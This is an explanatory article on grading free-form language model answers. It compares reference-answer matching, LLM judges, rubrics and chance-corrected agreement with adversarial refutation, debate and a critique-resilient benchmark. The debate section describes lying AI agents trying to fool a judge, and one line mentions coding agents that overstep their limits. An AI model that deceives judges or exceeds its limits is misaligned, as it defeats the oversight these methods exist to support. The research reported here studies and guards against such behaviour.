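# Refuting language model answers versus comparing them with reference answers

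## How free-form answers are scored

Developers and outside researchers test large language models to find out what they can do and to compare them. For a long time, many of these tests were multiple choice, and a short script checked whether the model's choice matched the answer key. But people who use the models rarely give them options to choose from. They type a question and read the reply, so a test that resembles ordinary use has to grade free-form text.

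Agreement-based benchmarks and adversarial refutation are competing ways to score free-form answers. An agreement-based benchmark gives every model the same fixed set of tasks and measures how often the outputs agree with human ratings or with reference answers, which are answers that the test makers fixed in advance as correct. In adversarial refutation, somebody tries to show that a particular answer is wrong, and the answer passes only if the attempts fail. There is also the stress test, in which testers pick or alter the inputs to make a model fail. To compare these methods, one first has to settle what "correct" means when nobody can write out all the correct answers.

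### The set of correct answers

*Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel et al., 2025) describes grading as deciding whether a model's response R belongs to A, the set of all texts that answer the question correctly.

If A has a single member, a program can simply compare two strings. Mathematics is a little harder, because one half can be written as 0.5, 3/6 or infinitely many other expressions, but a program can often use the rules of algebra to test whether two expressions are equal. Ordinary language has no such rules. "The shop shuts at six" and "you've got until 6 p.m." belong to the same A, along with more paraphrases than anyone could list. Multiple-choice tests avoid this problem by showing the model one correct text among several wrong ones, but the model then has to recognise a right answer instead of producing one.

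Open text is hard to grade for reasons that vary with the question. A single-answer question such as "What is the capital of Australia?" has one correct answer that people can word in many ways, so one reference answer can stand in for the whole of A as long as the grader recognises a paraphrase.

"Plan a week of dinners for a family of four" is a many-answer task. Two good plans can have no dish in common, and A contains thousands of other plans that look nothing like the reference plan. Many-answer tasks aren't always matters of taste. In *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025), models wrote feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students. Human experts could label each piece of feedback valid or invalid, but nobody could have listed all the valid feedback beforehand.

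"Should parents read a fifteen-year-old's messages?" is a contested task, meaning that competent people disagree about what counts as a right answer. Even if every possible answer could be listed, they would not agree on which ones belong in A, the set of correct answers. Chandak and colleagues assume that one can determine whether a response is true. That assumption fails for a contested task, so a score on it measures agreement with whoever set the standard.

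Many exam questions that seem to have a single correct answer no longer do once their multiple-choice options are removed. Chandak and colleagues took MMLU-Pro, a collection of 12,000 exam questions across many subjects, and used a model to remove those that make little sense without their options. They sampled 800 of the remaining 5,500, and two annotators accepted only 493 of these as both specific enough to answer without the options and limited to one correct answer. Law, psychology and history were much less well represented after this filtering. Of the 198 hard science questions in GPQA-Diamond, 126 remained.

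### Overlap scores, judges, rubrics and critics

The older automatic scores count shared words. BLEU, introduced in 2002 for machine translation, measures what share of the output's words and short word sequences also occur in a human translation, and penalizes outputs that are too short. ROUGE, introduced in 2004 for summaries, mainly measures how much of the reference's wording occurs in the output. Its variant ROUGE-1 counts single words, while ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that both texts contain in the same order, allowing gaps. Both scores are fast and take little compute, but they measure how closely an output resembles one member of A, not whether it belongs to A. Hashimoto's *Lecture 12*, from a Stanford course on language processing, gives an example in which someone asks a student whether the lectures are enjoyable, and the reference answer is "Heck yes!" The reply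 "Yup." scores 0 for overlap, while "Heck no!" scores 0.67.

*The illusion of a perfect metric* (2025), a review of such scores, reports that they have not reliably matched human judgement since their introduction, and that studies disagree even about which variant of ROUGE does best. In *A Critical Study of Automatic Evaluation in Sign Language Translation* (2025), paraphrasing alone cut BLEU to slightly less than half its value. *To What Extent Do Large Language Models Understand Bangla Idioms?* (2026) reports a correlation of only 0.15 between ROUGE-1 and human ratings of paraphrased Bengali idioms. BERTScore, which can credit synonyms because it compares words by the numerical vectors a language model assigns to them, reached 0.80 on its precision measure.

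Overlap scores still misjudge models' accuracy on current tests. In *BERT-as-a-Judge*, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026) graded 36 models on 15 tasks. They extracted each answer by pattern matching and, when the answer came from a passage, compared it with the key using ROUGE-L. On those passage tasks, this method underestimated the accuracy of Google's Gemma-3 27B by 28.7 points because the model's answers were wordier than the key, even though they almost always followed the required format. That error was measured against a language model's grades, which agreed with human annotators 97.5% of the time.

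A judge is a language model that grades an output, and judges are now the usual replacement for overlap scores. They are faster than human graders and cost less. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites an influential early result in which strong judges agreed with human preferences on general chat more than 80% of the time. A judge without a reference answer has to decide whether R is in A, which may require as much knowledge of the subject as the model under test has. A judge with a reference only has to decide whether R means the same as the reference. This is called answer matching, and on single-answer questions Chandak and colleagues found it much closer to human grading than judging without a reference. Matching is not always easier, though. If the task is to draw a network that contains a loop, finding the loop is simple, while comparing the drawing with another network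 is harder and irrelevant.

A rubric is a written list of criteria that the grader checks separately. For a question about a child's fever, a doctor might require that the answer give a temperature at which to seek help and that it not recommend aspirin. A reference answer is one member of A, while a rubric describes properties that the members share, so a rubric better suits tasks with many acceptable answers, such as summaries. Model graders in health care already score responses this way. A grader using a rubric can miss an error that no criterion covers. On a contested task, whoever chooses the criteria also decides in advance which position counts as correct.

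A critic is a person or model that looks for a specific error in an answer. A useful critic supplies a witness, a short piece of evidence that somebody can check without judging the whole answer. If a model writes that every odd number above 1 is prime, 9 is a witness. An adjudicator (a person, a program or another model) then decides whether the claimed error is real. One sound witness is enough to prove that R lies outside A, so no reference answer is needed. Finding no error proves much less, because the critic may have been weak. Tasks with many acceptable answers still allow witnesses, such as ham in a dinner plan for vegetarians. On contested tasks, the adjudicator often has no agreed standard for upholding an objection.

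### Attacking an answer and attacking a model

Researchers use the word "adversarial" for two activities that are easily confused. Attacking an answer means that a critic tries to show that a particular response to a particular question is wrong, which produces a verdict on that response. Attacking a model means varying the input until the model fails, which produces either an input that causes a failure or a failure rate over inputs selected for their difficulty.

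HANS, a 2019 test set that Hashimoto describes, is designed to expose models that rely on shortcuts in a standard task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another. One shortcut is to accept any conclusion whose words all appear in the same order in the first sentence. This often works, but it wrongly accepts that "the banker laughed" follows from "the senator near the banker laughed". HANS contains sentence pairs on which shortcuts of this type succeed and pairs on which they fail. Four models that had done well on an ordinary test had high accuracy on the first group and very low accuracy on the second.

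HANS uses adversarial inputs but grades the outputs by comparing them with reference answers. Conversely, a critic can try to refute answers to ordinary questions. How testers choose inputs is a separate decision from how they grade outputs, but a search for failing inputs always needs some grader to recognise failures.

### Catch rate and false alarm rate

Any grader can err by passing a wrong answer or failing a right one. Suppose people have checked 100 answers and found 90 right and 10 wrong, and a grader then scores the same 100.

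| | Grader flags it as wrong | Grader passes it |
|---|---|---|
| **Answer is wrong** | 5 | 5 |
| **Answer is right** | 5 | 85 |

The catch rate is the share of wrong answers that the grader flags, here 5 out of 10, or 50%. The false alarm rate is the share of right answers that it flags, here 5 out of 90, or about 6%. Neither rate means much alone, because a grader that flags every answer has a catch rate and a false alarm rate of 100%. For a critic, an answer counts as flagged once the adjudicator upholds the objection.

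Some judges tend to be too lenient and others too strict. In *UDHRBench* (2026), a test of how models handle human rights, the judges Grok, Gemini and Fanar missed violations more often than they flagged compliant answers, while ChatGPT did the opposite.

Both error rates distort the final score, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, work out by how much. Write c for the catch rate, f for the false alarm rate and θ for the true share of right answers. On average the grader passes a share of

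θ(1 − f) + (1 − θ)(1 − c).

With c at 70% and f at 10%, a model that is right half the time gets a score of 60%, and a model that is right 95% of the time gets 87%. The judge flatters weak models and shortchanges strong ones, with the crossover at 75%, and a true gap of 45 points shrinks to 27. If c and f are known, one can solve the expression for θ and undo the distortion:

θ = (share passed + c − 1) / (c − f).

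Estimating c and f requires answers that people have also graded. In one case that Lee and colleagues work through, it takes about 200 such answers to get an interval for θ narrower than 10 points. *Catching One in Five* (2026) sensibly argues that a measured miss rate should be used to correct the reported score, not just be listed beside it. No correction is possible when a grader's catch rate equals its false alarm rate. The denominator is then zero, because the grader flags right and wrong answers equally often and its verdicts carry no information.

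### Agreement beyond chance

Many papers report only raw agreement as evidence that a grader is reliable. Raw agreement is the share of items on which the grader and a human give the same verdict. The review *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) reports a median of 0.83 across 13 studies. When most answers are right, raw agreement can be high even if the grader is poor. Of the same 100 answers, 90 are right, so a grader that passed all 100 without reading them would agree with the human on 90%, as often as the grader in the table does, but would miss all 10 wrong answers.

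Chance-corrected agreement is meant to expose this. It has the form

(observed − expected) / (1 − expected),

where "observed" is raw agreement and "expected" is the agreement that two raters would reach if they handed out their verdicts at random in certain proportions. A value of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The two common versions, Cohen's κ and Scott's π, differ only in the proportions they use. Let p be the share of answers that the human marks right and q the share that the grader marks right.

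For κ, expected agreement is pq + (1 − p)(1 − q), where p and q are the proportions of answers that each rater marks right. The human marks 90% of the answers right and the indiscriminate grader marks all of them right, so expected agreement is 0.9 × 1.0 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.90. Observed agreement is also 0.90, so κ is 0.

π uses one pooled proportion for both raters, the average of p and q, which is 0.95 here. Expected agreement is therefore 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905, and π is (0.90 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about −0.05. The grader in the table also has 90% raw agreement but gets about 0.44 on both measures.

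The expected agreement for π equals that for κ plus (p − q)²/2, so π is never higher than κ, and the two are equal when the grader and the human pass the same share of answers. Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues switched from κ to π in *Judging the Judges* (2024) because passing too many answers is a mistake that the measure should count, and κ partly adjusts it away.

Some real judges come close to the indiscriminate grader. In Jain and colleagues' study of programming feedback, most of the 14 judges passed more than 96% of the valid feedback and caught less than 25% of the invalid. Only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, so a judge with rates of exactly 96% and 25% would still agree with the experts about 91% of the time, with κ near 0.24. On trivia questions, Thakur and colleagues found that judges with raw agreement above 90% could still give a model a score more than 10 points away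 from the one humans gave it.

A low κ can also be misleading when wrong answers are rare. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), which concerns coding agents that overstep their limits, reports a κ of 0.85 for one judge on one type of violation, but −0.01 and −0.02 on two others. Violations of those two types were rare, so the agreement expected by chance was already close to 1, and a few disagreements were enough to bring κ down to about zero. In such cases, it is better to look at the catch rate, along with the number of wrong answers it is based on.

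Whether a judge's κ or π is good depends on how well people agree with each other. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) compares each judge's κ with the ten pairwise values among its five human annotators. Human agreement on trivia is very high. Thakur and colleagues' annotators reached a π of about 0.96 with their own majority vote, and the best judge scored 0.08 lower. On a contested task, human agreement may be low. A judge that matches it has done as well as another person would, but this doesn't settle who is right.

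## The case for comparing answers with a reference

Someone has to decide what counts as a correct answer, and supporters of reference answers prefer to do so before any model has replied. A wrong answer, however fluent and confident, can't change a key written in advance and will still differ from it. The people who write the key also don't know which model it will favour.

A fixed key also lets anyone rerun the test. If a company reports that its model scores 84%, outsiders who have the tasks, the key and the grading program can check that score, and a model released next year can take the same test as one released today.

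### Sampling error

A score on a fixed set of tasks also has a margin of error that anyone can work out. Suppose the test makers draw n questions at random from a large pool, and a model answers a share p of them correctly. The standard error, which is the typical distance between that share and the model's true rate over the whole pool, is

√(p(1 − p)/n).

For a score of 80% on 400 questions, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2/400) = 0.02, or 2 points. About 95% of samples of this size would give a score within 4 points of the true rate. Halving the standard error takes four times as many questions.

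Giving every model the same questions makes comparisons more precise. Suppose model A scores 82% and model B scores 78%. If each answered its own random sample of 400 questions, the standard error of the 4-point gap would be 2.8 points, and the gap could easily be luck. If both answered the same 400, only the questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong would affect the gap. If A alone is right on 8% of the questions and B alone on 4%, the standard error is √((0.08 + 0.04 − 0.04²)/400), or 1.7 points, and the gap is more than twice that size.

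These formulas assume random sampling, which most test makers skip. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 17.1% drew even some of their tasks at random, and only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. They give the example of a benchmark that reuses questions from AIME, a mathematics contest that bars calculators. Its questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so the score wouldn't predict how well a model handles larger ones. Adding more AIME questions would shrink the standard error but not this bias. The formulas also don't account for grading mistakes.

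### Options that give the answer away

Multiple choice is the simplest use of a fixed answer key, but the options can contain clues to the answer. Chandak and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, to pick the right option without seeing the question. They trained it on each benchmark's training questions, or on half of the test questions if there were none, then measured its accuracy on held-out questions.

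On TruthfulQA v2, a test of common misconceptions with two options per question, the classifier scored 83%, where guessing gives 50%. The test's makers had released this second version because picking the odd one out worked well on the first. GoldenSwag is a subset of HellaSwag, an older common-sense test, filtered to remove known faults, including this kind of shortcut. The classifier scored 93% on GoldenSwag, compared with 87% on HellaSwag.

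Adding more options didn't solve the problem either. MMLU has four options per question and its successor MMLU-Pro has ten, many of them written by a language model. The classifier scored 39% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, and 41% on MMLU-Pro, where guessing gives 10%.

Some of the clues are easy to see. One MMLU-Pro question asks for the total change in entropy when a sample of nitrogen slowly doubles its volume at constant temperature. Nine of the ten options end in the unit J/K, and the correct option, 0, is the only one without it.

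These results show that the options leak information, but not that the models under test exploit it. Without the special training, Qwen3-4B scored only 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone.

### Matching free-form answers to the key

Answer matching removes the options from a multiple-choice question but keeps the correct answer as a reference. Chandak and colleagues first tried this on the hardest problems in MATH, a collection of competition mathematics, because a rule-based program can grade those answers reliably. They used Scott's π to measure how well each method's verdicts on one model's replies agreed with the program's.

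| Method | How it reaches a verdict | π |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | Takes the option to which the tested model gives the highest probability | 0.07 |
| Multiple choice | The tested model picks from all the options | 0.26 |
| Option by option | The tested model marks each option true or false separately | 0.43 |
| Judge without the key | DeepSeek-V3 decides whether the free-form reply is right | 0.72 |
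| Small matcher | Qwen3-1.7B compares the reply with the key | 0.97 |
| Large matcher | DeepSeek-V3 compares the reply with the key | 0.98 |

DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model), scored 0.72 without the reference answers and 0.98 with them. A model about 400 times smaller did almost as well. In multiple-choice testing, 85% of the errors came from passing a model on questions it got wrong when it had to produce the answer itself.

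A plausible average isn't enough to show that a grading method is accurate. The option-by-option method put the tested model's accuracy at about 50%, close to the 52% from answer matching, yet its π was only 0.43. Many of its individual verdicts were wrong, but the errors in the two directions nearly cancelled out.

Numbers and formulas can be graded without a language model, so the more important test was on answers in ordinary words. Two of the researchers graded replies from four models to questions from MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond. They used web search and calculators, and spent about a minute on each MMLU-Pro question and five on each GPQA-Diamond question. On the 493 and 126 questions left after filtering, matchers again did best. Even Qwen3-4B agreed with the two humans almost as closely as they agreed with each other. Judges without reference answers did worse, and multiple choice did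 worse still. When DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's o4-mini, two of the strongest judges, graded without reference answers, over 80% of their mistakes were wrong answers marked as correct.

The design favours matching in one respect, because the annotators also graded by comparing replies with the reference answers. Many questions were too specialised for them to answer. The results are good evidence that models can make this comparison about as well as people can, but they don't test whether the reference answers are right.

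A small classifier can do the matching in place of a general-purpose language model. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues trained one with 210 million parameters on about a million examples, each with a question, a reply, a reference answer and a grade. It takes about a fifth of a second per reply on a laptop processor. On two tests left out of its training, its grades matched those of a much larger model for 96.4% of replies on MMLU-Pro and 88.2% on CoQA, a reading comprehension test. The corresponding figures for pattern matching were 88.7% and 67.0%.

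The choice of method affects which models rank higher. When Chandak and colleagues switched from multiple choice to answer matching, GPT-4o Mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku rose in the rankings, while Gemma-3 27B fell considerably on MMLU-Pro, as did Llama-4 Scout on GPQA-Diamond. They suggest that the commercial models gained because their developers had optimised them for chat. Scores on GPQA-Diamond dropped by over 20%, and the best model they tested in 2025 got 60%, so a benchmark that had seemed almost solved still left room to distinguish between models. But with only 126 questions, the standard error at 60% is more than 4 points, so small changes in rank mean little. Changing the matcher caused no significant changes.

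Answer matching also cost no more than multiple choice across 17 models. Models write longer replies when they see options, because they often solve the problem first and then, if their result isn't listed, try again or go through the options one by one. The study's main gap is that nobody tried to fool the matchers. As a precaution, Chandak and colleagues advise publishing multiple-choice scores alongside the answer-matching scores.

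### Why matching is usually easier than verifying

The entropy question is easier to grade with a reference answer. Gemma-3 27B, answering without options, calculated 2.89 J/K, which is the change for the gas alone. The question was about the total change, which includes the surroundings and is zero. A matcher only has to compare 2.89 with 0, but a judge without the reference answer has to detect that the surroundings were left out. A judge that would have made the same mistake will probably accept the answer.

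Chandak and colleagues argue that if a question has one correct answer, anyone who can solve it can also verify a reply, by working out the answer and comparing. Someone who could only verify would have to try candidate answers one by one to find the right one, and the number of candidates can grow exponentially with the length of the answer. Verifying should therefore be easier in theory, but when they tested models on MMLU-Pro and MATH, the share of questions on which a model could accept the right option and reject every wrong one was close to the share it could answer unaided. A judge without the reference answer is therefore likely to struggle with much the same questions as the model it grades, whereas a matcher mostly has to recognise paraphrases and convert units.

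Checking an answer directly is sometimes easier than comparing it with a reference, as when the task is to draw a network that contains a loop. Comparison would also require the test makers to list every acceptable network in advance. A task can have infinitely many correct answers and still be easy to verify, as with "name an odd number." Comparison can also be hard because the answers are complicated. For example, a grader may have to decide whether two long proofs are really the same.

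### References for tasks with many good answers

Most tasks with many correct answers have no such simple check. Graders can still use matching if they supply several reference answers and accept a reply that matches any of them. Chandak and colleagues recommend this for questions with more than one correct answer, but a valid, unlisted reply would still fail. For translation, summaries, proofs and code, they suggest using rubrics or, where possible, running the code.

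A single reference can still help if the judge treats it as an example of good work. In *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) showed 11 judges pairs of outputs and counted how often they preferred the same one as human annotators. Guessing gives 50%. The judges averaged 73.7% with the researchers' own prompt and no reference, and 79.1% when they also saw an answer by GPT-4o and instructions on how to use it. Choosing the output more similar to that answer gave 77.7%. An older prompt that supplied the reference with little guidance gave 74.0%, so most of the benefit depended on telling the judge what the reference was for.

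GPT-4o was a stronger model than any of the 11 judges, and some of the gain probably came from its knowledge. That can't explain all of the gain, because GPT-4o's own judgements also improved when it had good references written by people.

### Expert rubrics

*PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) has 1,100 tasks in law and finance, with 19,356 rubric criteria in total. The tasks came from 182 professionals, who drew on their own work and on questions clients ask them.

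Each task has between 10 and 30 criteria, each with a weight between −10 and 10. A response loses points if it meets a criterion with a negative weight, for instance by discussing a section of the tax code that is irrelevant to the case. Each criterion must cover a single point, be answerable with yes or no, and include all the information needed to decide. A second expert reviewed every task, and in a later check of the finished rubrics, experts agreed on the validity of 93.9% of the criteria. The judge marks each criterion as met or not. It needs much less legal knowledge than a judge without a rubric, because the experts have already written down what to look for.

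To choose a judge, Akyürek and colleagues had two experts and several models grade the same responses to 101 tasks. The model they chose, o4-mini, agreed with the experts at an average Cohen's κ of 0.603, compared with 0.589 between the two experts. By that measure the judge is as good as another expert, but 0.589 is low for criteria written to leave little room for opinion.

Experts can agree with one another much more closely. *ProfBench* (Wang, Jung and colleagues, 2025) has rubrics for 80 tasks in physics, chemistry, finance and consulting. When additional experts regraded 1,127 of the criterion checks, agreement reached 0.912 on Fleiss' κ, a version of κ for more than two raters. The best judge scored 79.2% on macro-F1, which averages accuracy on met and unmet criteria, weighting both equally. If a judge and the humans mark the same share of criteria as met, that score corresponds to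 a κ of about 0.58. Judges therefore seem to do about equally well on the two benchmarks. They look as good as experts on PRBench because the experts there agreed less with one another.

Rubric grading is easier to make consistent than accurate. *Rubricon* (2026) tested newer graders against ProfBench's expert labels, and the best of them, GPT-5 mini, gave matching verdicts on 97.2% of criteria across eight runs. In *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, Claude Opus 4.5 gave the same verdict in all five runs on 99.2% of checks. But a judge can repeat the same mistake every time. In *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), clarifying the wording of rubrics made judges agree more with one another on a set of summaries, but no more with the human experts.

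Expert rubrics also take a long time to write. Wang and colleagues report that each ProfBench task took an annotator 10 to 20 hours. Rubrics can be generated automatically to save time, as in *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026). The paper's automated scores had a rank correlation of 0.54 with scores from human graders, which it describes as close to the agreement among the graders themselves.

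Rubrics don't resolve contested tasks. PRBench mostly avoids such tasks by allowing only criteria that a majority of readers should agree on, and its writers often specified a jurisdiction so that a legal question would have a more definite answer. Where people's ratings do differ, Bean and colleagues recommend reporting the spread of opinion instead of a single verdict. The score then shows how many people, and which people, would accept an answer.

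### Whether a benchmark measures what its name suggests

Critics often object that a high score on a test of "reasoning" may have little to do with reasoning, and even perfect grading doesn't resolve this objection. It concerns construct validity, the degree to which a score supports claims about the ability the test is meant to measure. Bean and colleagues found weaknesses in nearly every paper they reviewed. About a fifth of the benchmarks had no definition of what they measured, and 47.8% of the definitions given for the rest were contested. Fewer than 10% of benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 53.4% of the papers presented any evidence of construct validity.

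Skills that a test isn't meant to measure can also distort its scores. About a fifth of the benchmarks required a particular output format, so a model could lose marks for formatting even when its answer was correct. Publishing the questions lets anyone rerun a test, but public questions end up in training data. Some test makers now keep part of their questions private, which makes outside checking somewhat harder.

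Defenders of benchmarks reply that people read too much into the scores. Greg Burnham, who heads the benchmarking team at the research organisation Epoch AI, argued on an Epoch AI podcast that a model that does well on GPQA-Diamond can be expected to answer similar self-contained science questions, as long as it didn't train on the test. The benchmark doesn't measure how much this would help a working scientist. Bean and colleagues similarly consider the problem set GSM8K generally valid as a test of grade-school mathematics, though leaked questions have probably raised scores over time. They call for more care when people use it as evidence of logical reasoning.

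Burnham's colleague Tom Adamczewski was less satisfied. He pointed out that it is hard to say which tasks count as similar, and that in practice people want to generalise further. If someone had told him in 2020 that AI would be able to answer questions like GPQA's, he would have predicted much larger effects on the economy than he saw when models were scoring around 50%. He suspects that long, messy real-world tasks are inherently difficult to turn into a benchmark. These objections are a serious problem for the narrow reading of scores, because a test is of limited use if it supports claims only about near-copies of its own questions.

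A better answer is to test construct validity directly. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes two requirements from measurement theory. Benchmarks of the same ability should rank models similarly, and they should correlate less well with benchmarks of other abilities. Fixed tests make this practical because many models answer the same questions. The second requirement may be hard to check if the models that are best at mathematics are also best at everything else.

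The objection is about the choice of tasks, so it applies however the answers are graded. Critics examining replies to AIME questions would learn no more about a model's arithmetic with large numbers than someone checking the replies against an answer key.

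## The case for trying to refute an answer

Writing an answer key requires knowing the answers, but showing that an answer is wrong can require much less knowledge. Suppose a model states that n² + n + 41 is prime for every whole number n. The formula gives a prime for every n from 0 to 39, but n = 40 disproves the claim because it gives 1,681, which is 41 × 41.

The philosopher Karl Popper based his account of science on this asymmetry. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains that no amount of experience can verify a universal law, but one genuine counterexample refutes it. Scientists may keep a theory that has survived hard tests, but only provisionally. Popper also held that a test supports a theory only if the theory could have failed it, so passing a weak test gives a theory little support.

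A long answer can be refuted in the same way, because calling it correct means claiming that every step holds. But unlike a law of nature, an answer is finite, so a patient reader could in principle confirm it by checking every step. The case for refutation therefore depends less on logic than on how much work it takes to refute an answer compared with confirming it.

Somebody still has to decide whether to accept a counterexample, since the observation behind it may be mistaken. Popper compared this decision to a jury's verdict, which follows rules and evidence but may still be wrong. In adversarial refutation, the adjudicator makes the decision. This is easy in mathematics, since anyone can multiply 41 by 41, and it doesn't matter how the critic found the number. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) tests models on conjectures from mathematical research. Under its instructions, whoever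 reviews a proposed counterexample must distrust the accompanying derivation and recompute the decisive quantities. A flawed derivation doesn't by itself make the counterexample invalid.

### Finding an error and checking it

Checking one alleged error usually takes much less work than confirming that a whole answer is correct. A mathematician may need weeks to verify a 50-page proof, but only minutes to see that a line on page 31 divides by zero. Somebody has to find that line first, but a model that is faster or knows more than the person judging the answer can do the search.

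Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) turned this division of labour into a game in *AI safety via debate*. Two AI agents answer a question and then take turns making short statements, and a human judge picks the winner. The method depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." The paper proposed debate as a way to train AI systems on tasks too complicated for people to judge directly, not as a benchmark.

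One of their examples is counting primes. Suppose an agent says that there are 78,500 primes below one million. The true number is 78,498, but the judge can't count that far. The agent must also say how many of these primes are below 500,000 and how many are above. The judge checks that the two counts add up to 78,500. The opponent, who knows the true counts, then points to a half whose count is wrong, and the agent splits that half in the same way. After at most 20 splits, one number is left, and the judge tests whether it is prime.

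The same idea has a compact mathematical form. Let H be the judge's verdict, 1 for accept and 0 for reject. Without a critic, a judge can only ask whether some answer x to the question q looks acceptable, that is, whether H(q, x) = 1 for some x. With a critic, the condition becomes

∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1,

which means that there is an answer x that the judge still accepts after hearing any possible objection y. Further rounds of reply and counter-reply add more terms. Irving and colleagues show that if both sides play perfectly, a judge limited to quick calculations can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. Without a critic, the same judge is limited to NP, the problems whose solutions come with a short proof that a computer can check quickly. They call this an analogy, not a prediction about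 real systems. In a real test nobody can try every y, so "any possible objection" becomes "any objection that these critics happened to find".

The only formal experiment in "AI Safety via Debate" used handwritten digits instead of language. The judge was an image classifier that saw just six pixels of each picture. With random pixels, it named the right digit 59.4% of the time. Then an honest agent and a lying one, which could both see the whole picture, took turns choosing the pixels, and the honest agent won 88.9% of the time. The liar had to commit to a false digit at the start. When it didn't have to commit, the honest agent won only 74.4% of the time. A written answer also commits its author in advance, which helps a critic. But the liar in this experiment couldn't lie about the pixels themselves, whereas statements made in language can be false.

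Irving and colleagues had doubts about human judges too. People tend to accept arguments for what they already believe. A dispute over one lemma in a proof thousands of pages long may also depend on words that the judge has never seen.

Experiments with language models have given mixed results. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reviews work in which debate did not significantly beat asking the weaker judge directly, unless the debaters had information the judge lacked. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal had weaker models judge stronger models' solutions to programming problems and visual logic puzzles. In the baseline, the stronger model defended its solution unopposed. Adding a critic that could agree or disagree raised the judge's macro-F1 by 7 to 16 points in three of five model pairings. It made no difference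 in the other two, where the critic was no better than the judge at spotting wrong solutions.

In the three successful pairings, the judges accepted wrong solutions 7 to 10 points less often and rejected correct ones about as often as before. A single independent critique gave most of the benefit, and extra rounds of rebuttal added no measurable improvement. This is useful for benchmarks, because debating thousands of answers at length would be expensive.

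### A benchmark without an answer key

In *Benchmarking at the Edge of Human Comprehension*, Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026) used the same division of labour to build Critique-Resilient Benchmarking, which counts an answer as correct if no critic produces a valid witness against it.

Marro and colleagues' definition includes a set of critics, a verifier and a budget. The verifier receives the question, the answer and the witness, and must return a verdict of upheld, rejected or unresolved within a fixed budget of effort. The verifier must also be sound, meaning it never upholds an invalid witness. If it is sound, an upheld critique proves the answer wrong. An answer without an upheld critique has only survived these critics within this budget, and better critics may refute it later. Marro and colleagues consider this an advantage, because testers can rerun old questions with new critics instead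 of writing new questions.

A critic can make three kinds of claim: that the answer contains an error, that the question is ill-posed (for example, because it has two readings with different answers), and that the answer is too obscure to check because key steps are missing. The last kind matters because a model could otherwise make a wrong answer harder to refute by leaving out the steps that a critic might challenge.

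Each episode involves two models, an author and an answerer, and runs as follows.

1. The author writes a question and its own answer to it. The answerer may attack either, and the testers discard the question if the attack succeeds. Without this gate, an author could win by asking questions that nobody can answer.
2. The answerer submits an answer or gives up. Giving up counts as a loss.
3. The author either accepts the answer, in which case the answerer wins, or submits a critique with a witness.
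4. The two models debate the alleged error for up to five turns each, and either may concede early.
5. All the other models in the test vote on the claim. A unanimous verdict stands. Otherwise people read the claim, the witness and the debate, and decide. If they can't, the episode doesn't count.

Models also review their own questions, answers and critiques, and revise them up to five times before submitting them.

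One dispute that went to people concerned the size of an operator, a kind of mathematical transformation. The answer took the square root of the sum of the squares of certain numbers and called the result the "trace norm", which is actually the sum of their absolute values. For the numbers 3 and 4, the answer's formula gives 5 and the trace norm is 7. An adjudicator can confirm the error by looking up the definition, without following the rest of the answer. The answerer conceded, and several judges upheld the critique. GPT-3.5 voted against the critique even though it explained that the critique was valid. A single dissenting vote is enough to send a claim to people.

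### The ranking model

Counting wins would be unfair, because some authors write harder questions than others and nobody has labelled the questions by difficulty. Marro and colleagues therefore estimate difficulty and ability together, with a version of the Bradley-Terry model, a standard way to rate players from their wins and losses:

P(answer survives) = σ(β − α − δ), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ).

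The function σ turns any number into a probability, with 0 giving 50%. The term β is the strength of the answering model, and α is the strength of the author, which covers both how hard its questions tend to be and how well it spots errors in the answers. The term δ is how much harder this question is than the author's usual ones. If β is 2, α is 1 and δ is 0, the answer has a 73% chance of surviving. If the same author asks a harder question, with δ at 1, the chance falls to 50%.

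Adding the same amount to every β and every α would leave all the probabilities unchanged, so Marro and colleagues fix the average β at zero. They also assume in advance that extreme values are unlikely, because otherwise a model that won every episode would get an infinite rating. They report the ratings on a scale like chess Elo ratings, where a 400-point advantage means odds of ten to one.

α combines two abilities because win-loss records can't separate them. When an answer survives, the question may have been easy, or the author may have missed an error. An easy question should lower the author's rating as a writer of questions, and a missed error should lower its rating as a critic, but the recorded outcome is the same. Marro and colleagues warn against reading α as a general ability for this and other reasons. They have more confidence in β, although a missed error also gives the answerer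 a win that it didn't earn.

### The experiment with eight models

Marro and colleagues tested eight models in 44 areas of mathematics. Four were among the strongest of late 2025 (GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude 4.5 Opus and DeepSeek v3.2 Speciale) and four were weaker or older (Llama 4 Maverick, Phi-4, GPT-4o and GPT-3.5). Each model wrote one question per area, 352 in total. The other seven models tried to answer each question, which gives 2,464 possible pairs of a question and a model answering it.

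| What happened | Pairs |
|---|---|
| The question failed the gate | 567 |
| The answerer gave no answer | 78 |
| The author accepted the answer | 1,201 |
| The author criticised the answer | 618 |

The judges unanimously upheld 566 of the critiques and rejected 10, and 44 went to people. (These published counts add up to 620, two more than the number of critiques.)

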